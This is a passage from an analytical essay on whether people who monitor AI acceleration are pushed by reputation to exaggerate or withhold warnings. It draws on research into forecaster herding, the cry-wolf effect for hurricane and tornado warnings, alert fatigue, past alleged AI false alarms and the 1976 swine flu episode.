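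Marinovic and colleagues nevertheless call the evidence on analysts mixed. In 2010 Jegadeesh and Kim found that stock prices moved more when an analyst's recommendation to buy or sell was further from the consensus. Investors would react this way if they knew that analysts usually stay close to one another and so took a dissenting recommendation as a sign of strong evidence. But Jegadeesh and Kim inferred herding from investors' reactions, while the error tests compare analysts' earnings forecasts with what companies went on to earn. The same analyst might exaggerate their differences from the consensus in earnings forecasts, which people can soon check, but copy others' recommendations, which are harder to score.

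*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) offers a more detailed test on economists. It uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters predict US growth, inflation, interest rates and other variables each quarter. The paper separates how forecasters respond to public information from how they respond to everything else they learned. A forecaster trying to stand out should underuse public information, since rivals have it too, and overuse the rest, while one trying to stay close to the crowd should do the reverse.

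The forecasters behaved as if they wanted to stand out. For each percentage point that forecasters raised their predictions of real economic growth three quarters ahead, the predictions turned out about 0.34 points too high on average, with public information held fixed. The main measure of public information was the average forecast from the previous survey. When that average was one point above a forecaster's own earlier forecast, the new forecast turned out about 0.57 points too low. Forecasters gave too little weight to the earlier average for all 15 variables in the study, and too much weight to their other new information for most of them.

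Overconfidence could explain much of this, because people who overrate their own analysis also neglect other people's. Gemmi and Valchev therefore looked at forecasts by the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The staff write these forecasts for internal use, and the public sees them only five years later, so the staff can't win customers with a striking prediction. For most variables, the forecasts showed neither bias. The exceptions were government spending and, for public information, consumer prices.

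The comparison supports the contest explanation, but not conclusively. The central bank produces only one series of forecasts, so the estimates are imprecise. They rule out that its staff neglected public information as much as private forecasters did for housing construction, but not quite for real growth. The staff also pool their knowledge and may be less overconfident than individuals. However, private forecasters underused the previous survey average more than they underused the latest official data. Overconfidence alone doesn't obviously explain that difference, but a desire to stand out could, since it would make forecasters especially keen to move away from each other's numbers.

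Exaggeration made individual forecasts worse but improved their average. Gemmi and Valchev used a model of these incentives to estimate what forecasters really believed about growth, and the average of those estimated beliefs had a mean squared error about 1.5 times that of the published average. Honest forecasts all rely on the same public information, so averaging doesn't remove errors in it. Exaggerated forecasts rely more on each person's own evidence, whose errors tend to cancel out.

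This helps only if there are many forecasters with separate evidence, which AI monitors reading the same time-horizon chart don't have.

### Named and anonymous forecasts

Comparing named forecasts with anonymous ones, described earlier as a test for herding, could also reveal exaggeration. A cautious forecaster would give a number closer to the consensus when named than when anonymous, and a competitive forecaster would give one further from it. Overconfidence would affect a forecaster's named and anonymous numbers equally, so it would not explain a difference between them.

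Forecasters tend to reuse their existing forecasts when they answer surveys. The Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes forecasts without names, yet Gemmi and Valchev still found signs of competition in them. They explain this with evidence from a similar European Central Bank survey, in which more than 90% of participants in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest existing forecast rather than preparing a new one. Any slant in the forecasts they had prepared for clients would therefore carry over to the survey.

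Marinovic and colleagues suggest two reasons why forecasters might send the same numbers to named and anonymous surveys. Preparing a second forecast takes work that nobody rewards, and a forecaster who sent a different number to an anonymous survey might worry that its editor would notice. Earlier research found much the same overreaction in the Blue Chip survey, which names its forecasters, as in the anonymous American survey. Names may not matter, or forecasters may have sent the same numbers to both, so the similarity doesn't show that reputation has no effect.

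The central bank comparison avoids this problem because the bank's staff write for a different audience. But the forecasters differ too, not just the publicity. A clean test would use the same people, give them a reason to reconsider before answering in private, and reward only accuracy. An AI monitor's confidential forecast would reveal little if it simply repeated one the monitor had already published.

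### Why the findings conflict

Career stage explains part of the disagreement. In 2000 Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even after accounting for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Owen Lamont reported in 2002 that as economic forecasters grew older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. If they had departed from the consensus because they knew more, their accuracy should have improved.

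These results are compatible with the evidence of exaggeration. Hong and his colleagues measured how far analysts' forecasts were from one another, while the error tests measure how far they were from an honest forecast. Young analysts could therefore have exaggerated, but less than older ones did. Dismissals probably didn't create the age difference, since firing the boldest beginners would, if anything, leave a more cautious group of veterans.

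Lukyanov and Vlasova start from the opposite observation, that senior experts recommend risky moves less often than juniors but succeed more often when they do. This may differ from the pattern among analysts because every analyst's forecast can eventually be checked against the company's earnings, whereas nobody finds out whether these experts' safe advice was right. A senior expert can therefore protect a good name by recommending nothing risky. AI monitors are like the analysts when they publish dated numerical forecasts, but more like Lukyanov and Vlasova's experts when they decide whether to issue a warning at all.

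Publicity seems to matter as well. In 1999 David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied twenty years of forecasts of US economic growth in the Blue Chip survey. Forecasters in some industries strayed further from the consensus than those in others, which fits the researchers' theory that forecasters stray furthest when their employers gain most from publicity. One striking success can bring clients to a forecaster who sells economic advice, whereas the beginners Hong's team studied had more reason to worry about dismissal than to hope for fame.

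Findings about uncertainty conflict too. Reporters in the Bocconi laboratory were more honest when the answer was less certain, but Marinovic and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Robert Olsen in which herding increased with uncertainty. The two findings may involve different kinds of uncertainty. In the laboratory, Meloso and colleagues weakened the prior but kept the reporter's chance of having an informative ball at one half. In a real economy, a confusing year may make everyone's private evidence worse at the same time, which gives experts more reason to lean on the consensus. In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Ottaviani explains the researchers' advice that firms should trust experts more when the matter is uncertain. That advice is safest when the experts' own evidence is still good, but with AI acceleration, private evidence is often ambiguous and public opinion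 is unsettled as well.

The effect of reputation on forecasts also depends on whether experts can see what their rivals are doing. Participants in the economists' survey know the previous quarter's average but not one another's current answers, so they can move away from the old consensus without knowing where the new one will be. Stock analysts often publish one after another and can copy a particular forecast. Seeing rivals' work may also affect how much evidence experts collect. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which competition could be associated with more evidence gathering when people knew nothing about their peers, but was associated with less when they could see their peers' actions or performance.

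### How far this applies to AI monitors

Like AI monitors, economists and stock analysts combine public data with their own evidence or judgement, know what other experts have said, and have an audience that remembers a headline number. Many also compete for attention. If AI monitors behaved like these professionals, they would exaggerate their views more often than they would tone them down.

Monitors of AI acceleration differ most from financial analysts and economists in how often their forecasts can be scored. Companies report earnings every quarter, and official statistics give economists new results about as often. Reporters in the Bocconi experiment played 64 rounds but learned only in the 80% rounds, where they came to lie more often. A monitor of AI acceleration makes far fewer major calls.

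Frequent scoring probably encourages boldness. It lets forecasters learn how good they are, gives them another chance after a mistake and allows them to be ranked. AI monitors have fewer of these reasons to exaggerate. In one respect they are more like the inexperienced analysts, who could lose their jobs over a single bold error, though an analyst can build a record within a few years and a monitor of acceleration can't. Evidence that established forecasters exaggerate is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will handle a rare warning. It is more relevant to routine predictions, such as the benchmark score a model will reach by the end of the year.

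Infrequent scoring also makes bias hard to detect. In the speed-up example, the contest forecaster's reports correlate with their errors at about 0.23. A researcher would need roughly 145 independent forecasts for a four-in-five chance of detecting that correlation at the usual standard of statistical significance. Shading produces a stronger correlation, about −0.45, but detecting it would still take nearly 40 independent forecasts. Asking 40 monitors about the same acceleration would not provide independent forecasts, because one surprise in the outcome would affect all their errors.

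## Whether people stop heeding warnings after false alarms

A monitor that holds back an uncertain warning may be protecting its reputation, but it can also say it is protecting its audience. If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, a monitor that warns too readily will be ignored when the danger is real. Disaster researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. They have looked for it mainly in storm warnings, which are wrong often enough to study, and they disagree about how large it is.

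Their usual measure is the false-alarm ratio, the share of issued warnings that turn out to be false alarms. It is about 75% for tornado warnings in the United States. People can still have good reason to heed a warning that is usually wrong, because a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking whenever the chance of the event is above C/L. A family that would rather make fifty trips to the basement than be upstairs once when a tornado hits should go down whenever the risk to its house is above 2%. In the earlier example, the chance of an AI acceleration given the alarming data was only 17%, but a warning based on that data could be worth heeding for the same reason. The cry-wolf effect matters because it might lead people to ignore warnings that are still worth heeding.

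### Hurricanes that missed

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether the first needless evacuation had made people less willing to leave for the second. Less than two weeks after Fran, their team interviewed people at the entrances of large stores, including 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach (Dow, 1998, *Crying Wolf*).

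In those two towns, 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times, so the public doesn't seem to have stopped heeding warnings. But Fran was the stronger storm, and some of the people who stayed for it might have left if Bertha had never happened. The reasons people gave are more informative. Asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, 21% said no (elsewhere in the same talk, Dow puts the group at almost a third). Only a few of them mentioned the recent misses. The largest group thought their homes were safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. Of those who said no, 81% had not left for either storm, so most were already reluctant before Bertha missed.

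Officials' credibility fared worse than evacuation rates. Asked for their most reliable source, 15–18% of residents named the Weather Channel and 6–8% the governor's office. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. Dow saw this as a significant loss of official credibility, but nobody had asked the same residents before Bertha, so the false alarms may not have caused it. People can evidently keep taking a danger seriously while getting their information from someone other than officials. That would matter a lot to a monitor that cares about its own standing, but the public is no less safe if the other source is good.

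Later hurricane research has mostly found that false alarms have weak effects. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) pooled 38 studies of real evacuations and 11 of hypothetical ones, and found that people who received official warnings were consistently more likely to leave, with a correlation of around 0.36 in the real evacuations. Only five studies in this literature looked at people who had previously evacuated unnecessarily. Four found that such people were less likely to leave again, but the average correlation was −0.06, too weak to distinguish from zero.

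There is better evidence that near misses change how people see the hazard itself. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin gave people imaginary scenarios, some of which mentioned an earlier storm that could have done damage but by luck did not. People who read about the lucky escape were less inclined to protect themselves, apparently because they mistook luck for safety, not because they had lost faith in forecasters. Randy Wayne White, a Florida resident, sat out Hurricane Ian and says he would never do it again. He blames only himself, but he told WUFT's *The Psychology of Risk* (2023) that "the Irma effect" had played a part, referring to a 2017 hurricane that had also threatened Florida.

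*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) points out that hardly any studies have followed the same people through several evacuations. Most data sets record what people say they would do, or what they did in a single disaster. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a paper written during the COVID-19 pandemic, cites many reports of compliance falling after repeated false alarms about wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides. It also notes that evacuating is exhausting, so people might tire of leaving home even if they still believed every warning.

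### Tornadoes and the local false-alarm ratio

Tornado warnings are much more frequent than hurricane evacuations, and the share of warnings that are false varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) makes this comparison for US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of local warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries were 14–32% higher, depending on how the study defined the area and the period.

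Those numbers are large and come from real casualties. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone had sheltered. Areas with many false alarms may, for example, have storms that are hard to read on radar, and people may be less prepared for such storms for reasons unrelated to trust. The regression controls only for other influences that the economists could measure.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues report 804 telephone interviews with households, each completed within a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They asked people what they had done and compared the answers with the official false-alarm ratio in each person's county over three years. For each extra percentage point in the ratio, the odds that a person had taken any protective action fell by about 2%. At that rate, someone with a 70% chance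 of acting would have about a 66% chance in a county whose ratio was ten points higher. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing fell by about 5% a point.

As far as the team knew, this was the first direct statistical evidence that false alarms change what people do, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the sample responded. The 804 people interviewed also came from only 17 places, ranging from the Bronx to rural Oklahoma, and everyone in a county has the same official false alarm ratio. The study therefore had at most 17 different ratios to compare, so a few unusual places could produce the whole pattern.

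By contrast, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. Their four surveys in the southeastern United States had 4,162 respondents in total, about five times as many as Trainor and colleagues had. They concluded that worries about false alarms making the public complacent may be overblown.

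Some of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Whether someone dies in a tornado depends on the strength of the house and the time of day as well as on whether they took cover, while survey answers depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Geography may matter too, because the casualty research covered the whole country and the 2019 surveys covered one region, where false-alarm ratios presumably vary less and an effect would be harder to detect. The 17 events were also an unusual sample, since 14 of them produced a confirmed tornado. I think the casualty result is stronger evidence than either survey that something goes wrong in areas with high false-alarm ratios, but weaker evidence that distrust is the reason.

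### The ratio people think they live with

Residents mostly don't know how often local tornado warnings are false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of local false alarms from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas. The official false alarm ratio did not predict people's ratings after the researchers controlled for other factors. Lim and colleagues likewise found no correlation between actual and perceived false alarm rates, and their respondents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings.

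One reason is that the public and the National Weather Service define false alarms differently. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, 41% defined a false alarm roughly that way, as a reasonable prediction that didn't come true. Another 35% reserved the term for warnings that nobody had good reason to issue, including mistakes and lies. About 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. Someone who saw a funnel cloud pass overhead without touching down might count that warning as a success.

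Neither team found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to act, which we would expect if false alarms worked by making people think warnings were unreliable. In the telephone interviews, the perceived frequency of false alarms made no significant difference to what people did. In the southeastern surveys, people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take protective action, as were people who thought the alerts were accurate. Perhaps people who pay close attention to the weather both notice false alarms and take shelter, but that is a guess.

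The official ratio predicted behaviour in one study without predicting what people believed about it. People may learn to react less without being able to say why, or the counties may differ in some other way. Either explanation makes questionnaires about trust a poor test for the cry-wolf effect. *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006) surveyed 419 residents of Denver's floodplains, of whom 78% wanted more warnings even if that meant more false alarms, and 77% denied that one or two false alarms would reduce their confidence. Only 16.5% of those who received the survey replied, and Barnes cautions that what people say they will do may differ from what they do.

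### Experiments with false alarms

In an experiment, researchers can set the number of false alarms themselves, so differences between counties can't confuse the result. In the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks that he then cancelled. He found that every false alarm made the warning system less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. But his volunteers couldn't consult neighbours or check the television, which people in a real emergency can usually do.

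Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn used a more lifelike task in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants saw a forecast low and a recommendation from a computerised adviser before each decision, and their pay depended on how well they decided. The researchers varied how often the adviser recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

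False alarms made people moderately less likely to follow the advice, but decisions were worse both when the adviser raised very many false alarms and when it raised very few. In the smallest comparison, cutting the false-alarm ratio from 68% to 64% made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions. This isn't surprising, because an observer would need to see about 2,200 recommendations from each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of cutting the ratio from 68% to 30%. It does suggest that a weather service would gain very little trust by lowering its ratio a few points, which may be all it can manage.

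Some participants also saw the probability of freezing, and they complied more and made better decisions. A recommendation alone looks the same whether the chance of ice is 20% or 90%. Suppose salting a road costs a sixth as much as letting it ice over, so that salting saves money on average whenever the chance of ice is above 17%. A participant who salts when the forecast is 20% will find the salt unnecessary four times in five, but would have expected this from the forecast. The same mild nights would look like bad advice to a participant who saw only the recommendation.

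People have drawn opposite lessons from this experiment. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* presented it as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, and Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) stated the effect as fact in its headline. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper that models flood warnings, describes the effects in the same experiment as very small. Both readings are defensible, because a large change in the ratio had some effect but a small change had no measurable effect.

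Missed events also reduce trust in forecasts, which the fable of the boy who cried wolf leaves out. In 2023 Katharina Hembach-Stunden, Tobias Vorlaufer and Stefanie Engel published an online experiment in which participants received ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection against an extreme season. Nautilus reports that people whose forecasts often raised false alarms bought less protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe season.

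An audience can therefore lose faith in reassurance as well as in alarms. If a monitor of AI progress repeatedly reported no acceleration and then turned out to have missed one, people might not believe its later reports of no acceleration. In the experiment, this loss of trust made people spend more on protection than they needed to, which is wasteful but less dangerous than being unprepared. The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to AI, because the stakes were only points and the paper concerned seasonal weather.

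### When fewer warnings protect more people

Even if false alarms reduce people's response, a monitor that warns less often also misses more events. The table compares two policies over 1,000 years in which AI progress accelerates in 50. The eager monitor warns whenever its data look alarming, as in the earlier example with a 5% prior. The strict monitor warns only when its data are unusually strong. For illustration, it catches half of the accelerations and raises as many false alarms as correct ones. A listener acts on 70% of the strict monitor's warnings. In the last two rows, people's response falls as the false-alarm ratio rises, at the rates Trainor and colleagues found.

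| | Eager monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerations with a warning | 40 | 25 |
| False alarms | 190 | 25 |
| False-alarm ratio | 83% | 50% |
| Accelerations the listener acts on, if false alarms have no effect | 28 | 17.5 |
| The same, if response falls as it did for any protective action | 22 | 17.5 |
| The same, if response falls as it did for sheltering | 13 | 17.5 |

The eager monitor does better unless its false alarms cut the listener's response by more than about 37%. Only the steeper of the two estimates puts the reduction above that level. Tornado figures can't be applied to AI with any confidence, but the table shows that the size of the cry-wolf effect matters more than its existence, because a small effect doesn't justify withholding warnings.

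The comparison leaves out the burden of acting on false alarms. Going down to the basement takes a few minutes, while delaying an AI model can cost a company a great deal of money. If false alarms had no effect on the response, the eager monitor's listener would take a step like that in well over a hundred years that turned out to be normal. That burden is a good reason for a monitor to be strict about when it warns, but it is separate from fatigue, and a monitor that blamed fatigue would be hiding the real trade-off.

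*Socio-meteorology* cites earlier work by Roulston and Smith, which found that the thresholds at which weather services issue warnings make sense only if the cry-wolf effect is taken into account. If only the costs of precautions and damage mattered, forecasters should warn more often than they do. The thresholds alone fit two explanations. Forecasters may be right that false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. They may also dislike being wrong, as the reputational models predict, and use the cry-wolf effect to justify warning less often.

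People may be more willing to heed warnings if false alarms harm the warner. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* models an authority that decides whether to order an evacuation and a public that decides whether to obey. In the model, better detection of threats can restore obedience, but so can making orders more burdensome for the authority, because people then infer that it wouldn't give one lightly. The reputational penalty that discourages an AI monitor from warning could therefore also make people more likely to believe its warnings.

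### Too many messages

People can also stop responding because there are too many warnings, even if every one is correct. A monitor that has lost trust through false alarms should make its warnings more accurate, and each correct warning ought to rebuild some of that trust. But when the problem is volume, a correct but minor warning makes it worse by using up attention.

The clearest evidence on the effect of message volume comes from public health. Janet Baseman and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, ran a trial with 528 health-care providers, most of whom received public-health messages by email, fax or text. Interviewers telephoned them five to ten days after a message to ask what it had said. For each additional message a week that providers received from local public-health agencies, their odds of remembering the trial's message fell by about 41%.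 A provider with a 50% chance of remembering it would have about a 37% chance with one extra message a week.

This can happen even when none of the extra messages are wrong. But the trial randomised how messages were delivered, not how many other messages providers received. Agencies send more messages when more is happening, and providers may remember less in those weeks because they are busy. The trial also measured what providers remembered, and a doctor could forget a bulletin but still recognise the disease it described, or remember the bulletin and do nothing.

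Much of the talk about fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic concerned weariness with the precautions themselves, which is different from ceasing to heed warnings. In March 2020 British officials worried that people would tire of restrictions if these began too early, and more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. *Behavioral Fatigue* discusses whether the idea was a real phenomenon, a naïve construct or a policy contrivance. Anna Petherick and colleagues examined what people in 14 countries said they were doing during 2020 in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (2021). Physical distancing, which is hard to keep up, declined somewhat, while mask-wearing, which is easy and becomes a habit, increased. People who had stopped listening to health warnings would presumably have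 given up both.

This suggests that the response to AI warnings will depend on what heeding them would require. Officials might keep reading reports and holding hearings, which takes little effort, for years after they had become unwilling to support measures that slow the industry. An observer could easily mistake that unwillingness for disbelief in the warnings.

The total number of warnings people receive is also harder for one monitor to control. Nautilus reports that US authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to mobile phones in the system's first decade, under policies that varied from place to place. The disaster researcher Jeannette Sutton notes that someone who turns off alerts after getting too many missing-person messages may then miss a tornado warning. A METR report on acceleration competes for attention with company announcements, open letters and other monitors'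 forecasts, and METR can't reduce its audience's fatigue by being accurate. In the tornado surveys, though, Lim and colleagues found no sign that people in counties with more warnings were less likely to act.

The most convincing case of outright disbelief comes from Carnation, a small town in Washington state below a dam whose warning siren gave eight false alarms in four years. The first time, in July 2020, a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed, and residents fled or prepared to die. On later occasions, according to Nautilus, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time to wait for people and found that "nobody's coming up". These alarms came from mistakes and malfunctions in the warning system when there was no danger, whereas a storm that turns away at the last moment still shows people that the forecaster had seen a real threat.

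### Alleged false alarms about AI

Critics who say that AI experts have cried wolf usually begin with GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced this language model, which could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but released only a small version. OpenAI said people might use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It described withholding the full model as an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure this was the right decision. Many headlines reduced this to an AI that was too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that the model could do the things OpenAI feared.

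OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November 2019, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Judged by the headlines, the warning was a false alarm, but OpenAI's own statement is harder to judge because it had named a possible danger and given itself some time to look for it. Much better models later made automated spam and fake articles common, so the concern was reasonable for the technology but premature for that model.

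The warnings that critics have added to the list since then differ a good deal in what they claimed:

- In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation. The laboratories did not pause and no catastrophe followed, but the letter had not predicted one within six months.
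- In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave neither a date nor a probability.
- In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and pointed to AI and the year's many elections. Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms during major elections that year.
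- In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later that was plainly untrue of the software industry as a whole.

The election warning is closest to an ordinary false alarm, since it had a deadline and the feared flood did not arrive, at least on the platforms of the company that measured it. Amodei's forecast is most like a report of acceleration. It was too early for the industry in general, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A forecaster who warned of a hurricane on Monday would get some credit if it came on Thursday, but people who remember only Amodei's missed deadline will group his forecast with the warning about GPT-2.

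The two statements from 2023 can't be false alarms in the weather service's sense, because nothing that has happened so far could show them to be wrong. They may still have the effect of false alarms. The public in the tornado interviews didn't use the official definition either, and someone who has heard for years that AI might end the world, and sees that it hasn't, may react much as people do to a near miss, coming to think AI less dangerous without thinking any worse of the experts. Jones's complaint about "tech bros" crying wolf, by contrast, is that the warnings were insincere, which is closer to how the 35% in the tornado interviews understood a false alarm.

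### What polls can and cannot show

Public concern about AI is high and has grown since 2021, which suggests that these episodes have not worn out the public. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), which includes that poll, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

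These figures are strong evidence against the idea that GPT-2 or the 2023 letters made the public stop worrying, but much weaker evidence that people still heed warnings. Pew's figure rose between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT had introduced many people to the technology, so they may have been reacting to AI itself, or to news about jobs and cheating in schools. Concern might also have been even higher without the false alarms. And a person can be very worried about AI and still ignore the next monitor's report, just as residents of the South Carolina coast kept worrying about hurricanes but paid little attention to the governor.

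In tornado research, residents told interviewers that false alarms were rare, yet in one study those who lived with more of them did less to protect themselves. A poll about AI could miss warning fatigue in the same way. It would be more useful to take two similar groups, remind one of earlier warnings that had come to nothing, show both the same new warning, and compare what they do.

The largest gap in the research concerns officials. Ordinary citizens can do little in response to a report that AI research is accelerating. In practice, such a report is meant for a few hundred people in governments and companies, and we can learn almost nothing about them from national polls. These people read many more warnings than the public does, so they are more likely to tire of them. They also remember who issued the last one. But they can ask a monitor for its evidence and probabilities, and the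 road-salting experiment suggests that this would make them more forgiving of a false alarm. Public concern may push them to act even if they have grown sceptical, or they may hold hearings to satisfy voters and change nothing. To find out, a researcher would have to follow the same offices through several warnings, some right and some wrong, and record what each office decided, much as *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* recommends for evacuees.

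## What false alarms, missed events and lost access cost the monitor

A false alarm can harm a monitor even if the public keeps heeding its warnings, because employers, funders and critics remember the mistake. Staying silent before an event can also harm it. The monitor needs to be surer before warning if a false alarm would harm it more than silence would.

### How sure a monitor needs to be

Let F be what a false alarm costs the monitor and M what a missed event costs it, in the same units. If the monitor thinks the event has probability p, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM. The warning is cheaper when

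p > F/(F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed event are equally bad for the monitor, it waits to warn until the event is more likely than not. If a missed event is nine times as bad, it warns once the probability reaches 10%. The monitor with a 5% prior and alarming data, which together put the chance of an acceleration at 17%, would then warn. About five in six such warnings would be false, even with no error of judgement. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance, which isn't wasted if the house doesn't burn down.

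If a correct warning also earns praise, M includes that gain and represents the whole difference between having warned and having kept quiet when the event happens. In the earlier example, where people checked warnings but never silence, the monitor gained about 9.4 points of reputation from a correct warning and lost 37.5 from a false one. The formula gives a threshold of 37.5/(37.5 + 9.4), or 80%, the same as before.

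Nothing ensures that the monitor's threshold for warning matches its audience's. The family that should go to the basement whenever the risk to its house is above 2% wants a forecaster who warns at 2%. A self-interested forecaster would warn at 2% only if missing a tornado hurt it 49 times as much as a false alarm.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured F or M for an AI monitor, and it isn't obvious how to combine a lost grant, an embarrassing headline and a bad conscience into a single number.

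### Warnings that prevent the event

A warning can look false because it worked. Suppose the event is coming, people act on the warning, and their action averts it with probability a. The audience sees that nothing happened and blames the monitor as it would for any false alarm. The expected cost of warning rises to (1 − p)F + paF, and the threshold becomes

p > F/(M + (1 − a)F)

The table shows how sure the monitor must be.

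| Cost of a missed event | Warning averts nothing | Warning averts half of events | Warning averts 90% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cost of a false alarm | 67% | 100% | Never warns |
| Equal to a false alarm | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| Three times a false alarm | 25% | 29% | 32% |
| Nine times a false alarm | 10% | 11% | 11% |

The correction hardly matters to a monitor that mainly fears missing an event. But a monitor hurt equally by false alarms and missed events becomes more reluctant to warn the more good its warning would do, even though the public then has more reason to want one. Precautions that cost a tenth of the damage they might prevent are worth taking above a 20% risk if they work half the time, and above an 11% risk if they work 90% of the time.

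The formula assumes that people can't tell a prevented event from one that was never going to happen. Sometimes they can, as when a flood wall visibly holds back a river. But people still disagree about whether the work on the year-2000 computer bug prevented a disaster. Programmers spent years fixing old code and few serious failures followed, but countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, had few failures too. A slowdown in AI research after a warning would probably start a similar argument.

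### Two flu warnings and an Ebola outbreak

In early 1976 a swine flu virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected more than 200 others. David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford agreed. The virus never spread beyond the base. More than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer, who had run the agency for about eleven years.

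Califano then commissioned a study from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard, published in 1978 as *The Swine Flu Affair*. They found that experts had privately put the odds of a pandemic at between about 2% and 20%. By the formula, acting on a 20% chance makes sense if missing a pandemic is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2%, it must be more than 49 times as bad. Many people would accept ratios like these, given the 1918 pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg objected less to the worry than to how officials had handled their uncertainty. Officials had made a single decision to produce the vaccine and inject it, when they could have produced it, stored it and waited for a second outbreak.

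Sencer's dismissal is imperfect evidence of how much a false alarm harms the person who raises it. The vaccination programme harmed people, which a warning alone wouldn't have done, and a new administration was choosing its own officials. The dismissal also didn't end his career, as he later became New York City's health commissioner. In 2006 he and his former colleague Donald Millar still argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact.

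The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009. Critics treated this as a false alarm, although a new virus had spread around the world. The virus was milder than many had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and several governments had vaccine left over. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, while the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some WHO advisers had undisclosed ties to drug companies. The charge of exaggeration had been circulating for two years when a 2012 study estimated that the virus had killed around 280,000 people in its first year, many of whom had never been tested.

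WHO asked Fineberg to chair a review, which reported in 2011. The review found no evidence of misconduct but criticised WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret. The director-general, Margaret Chan, won a second term in 2012.

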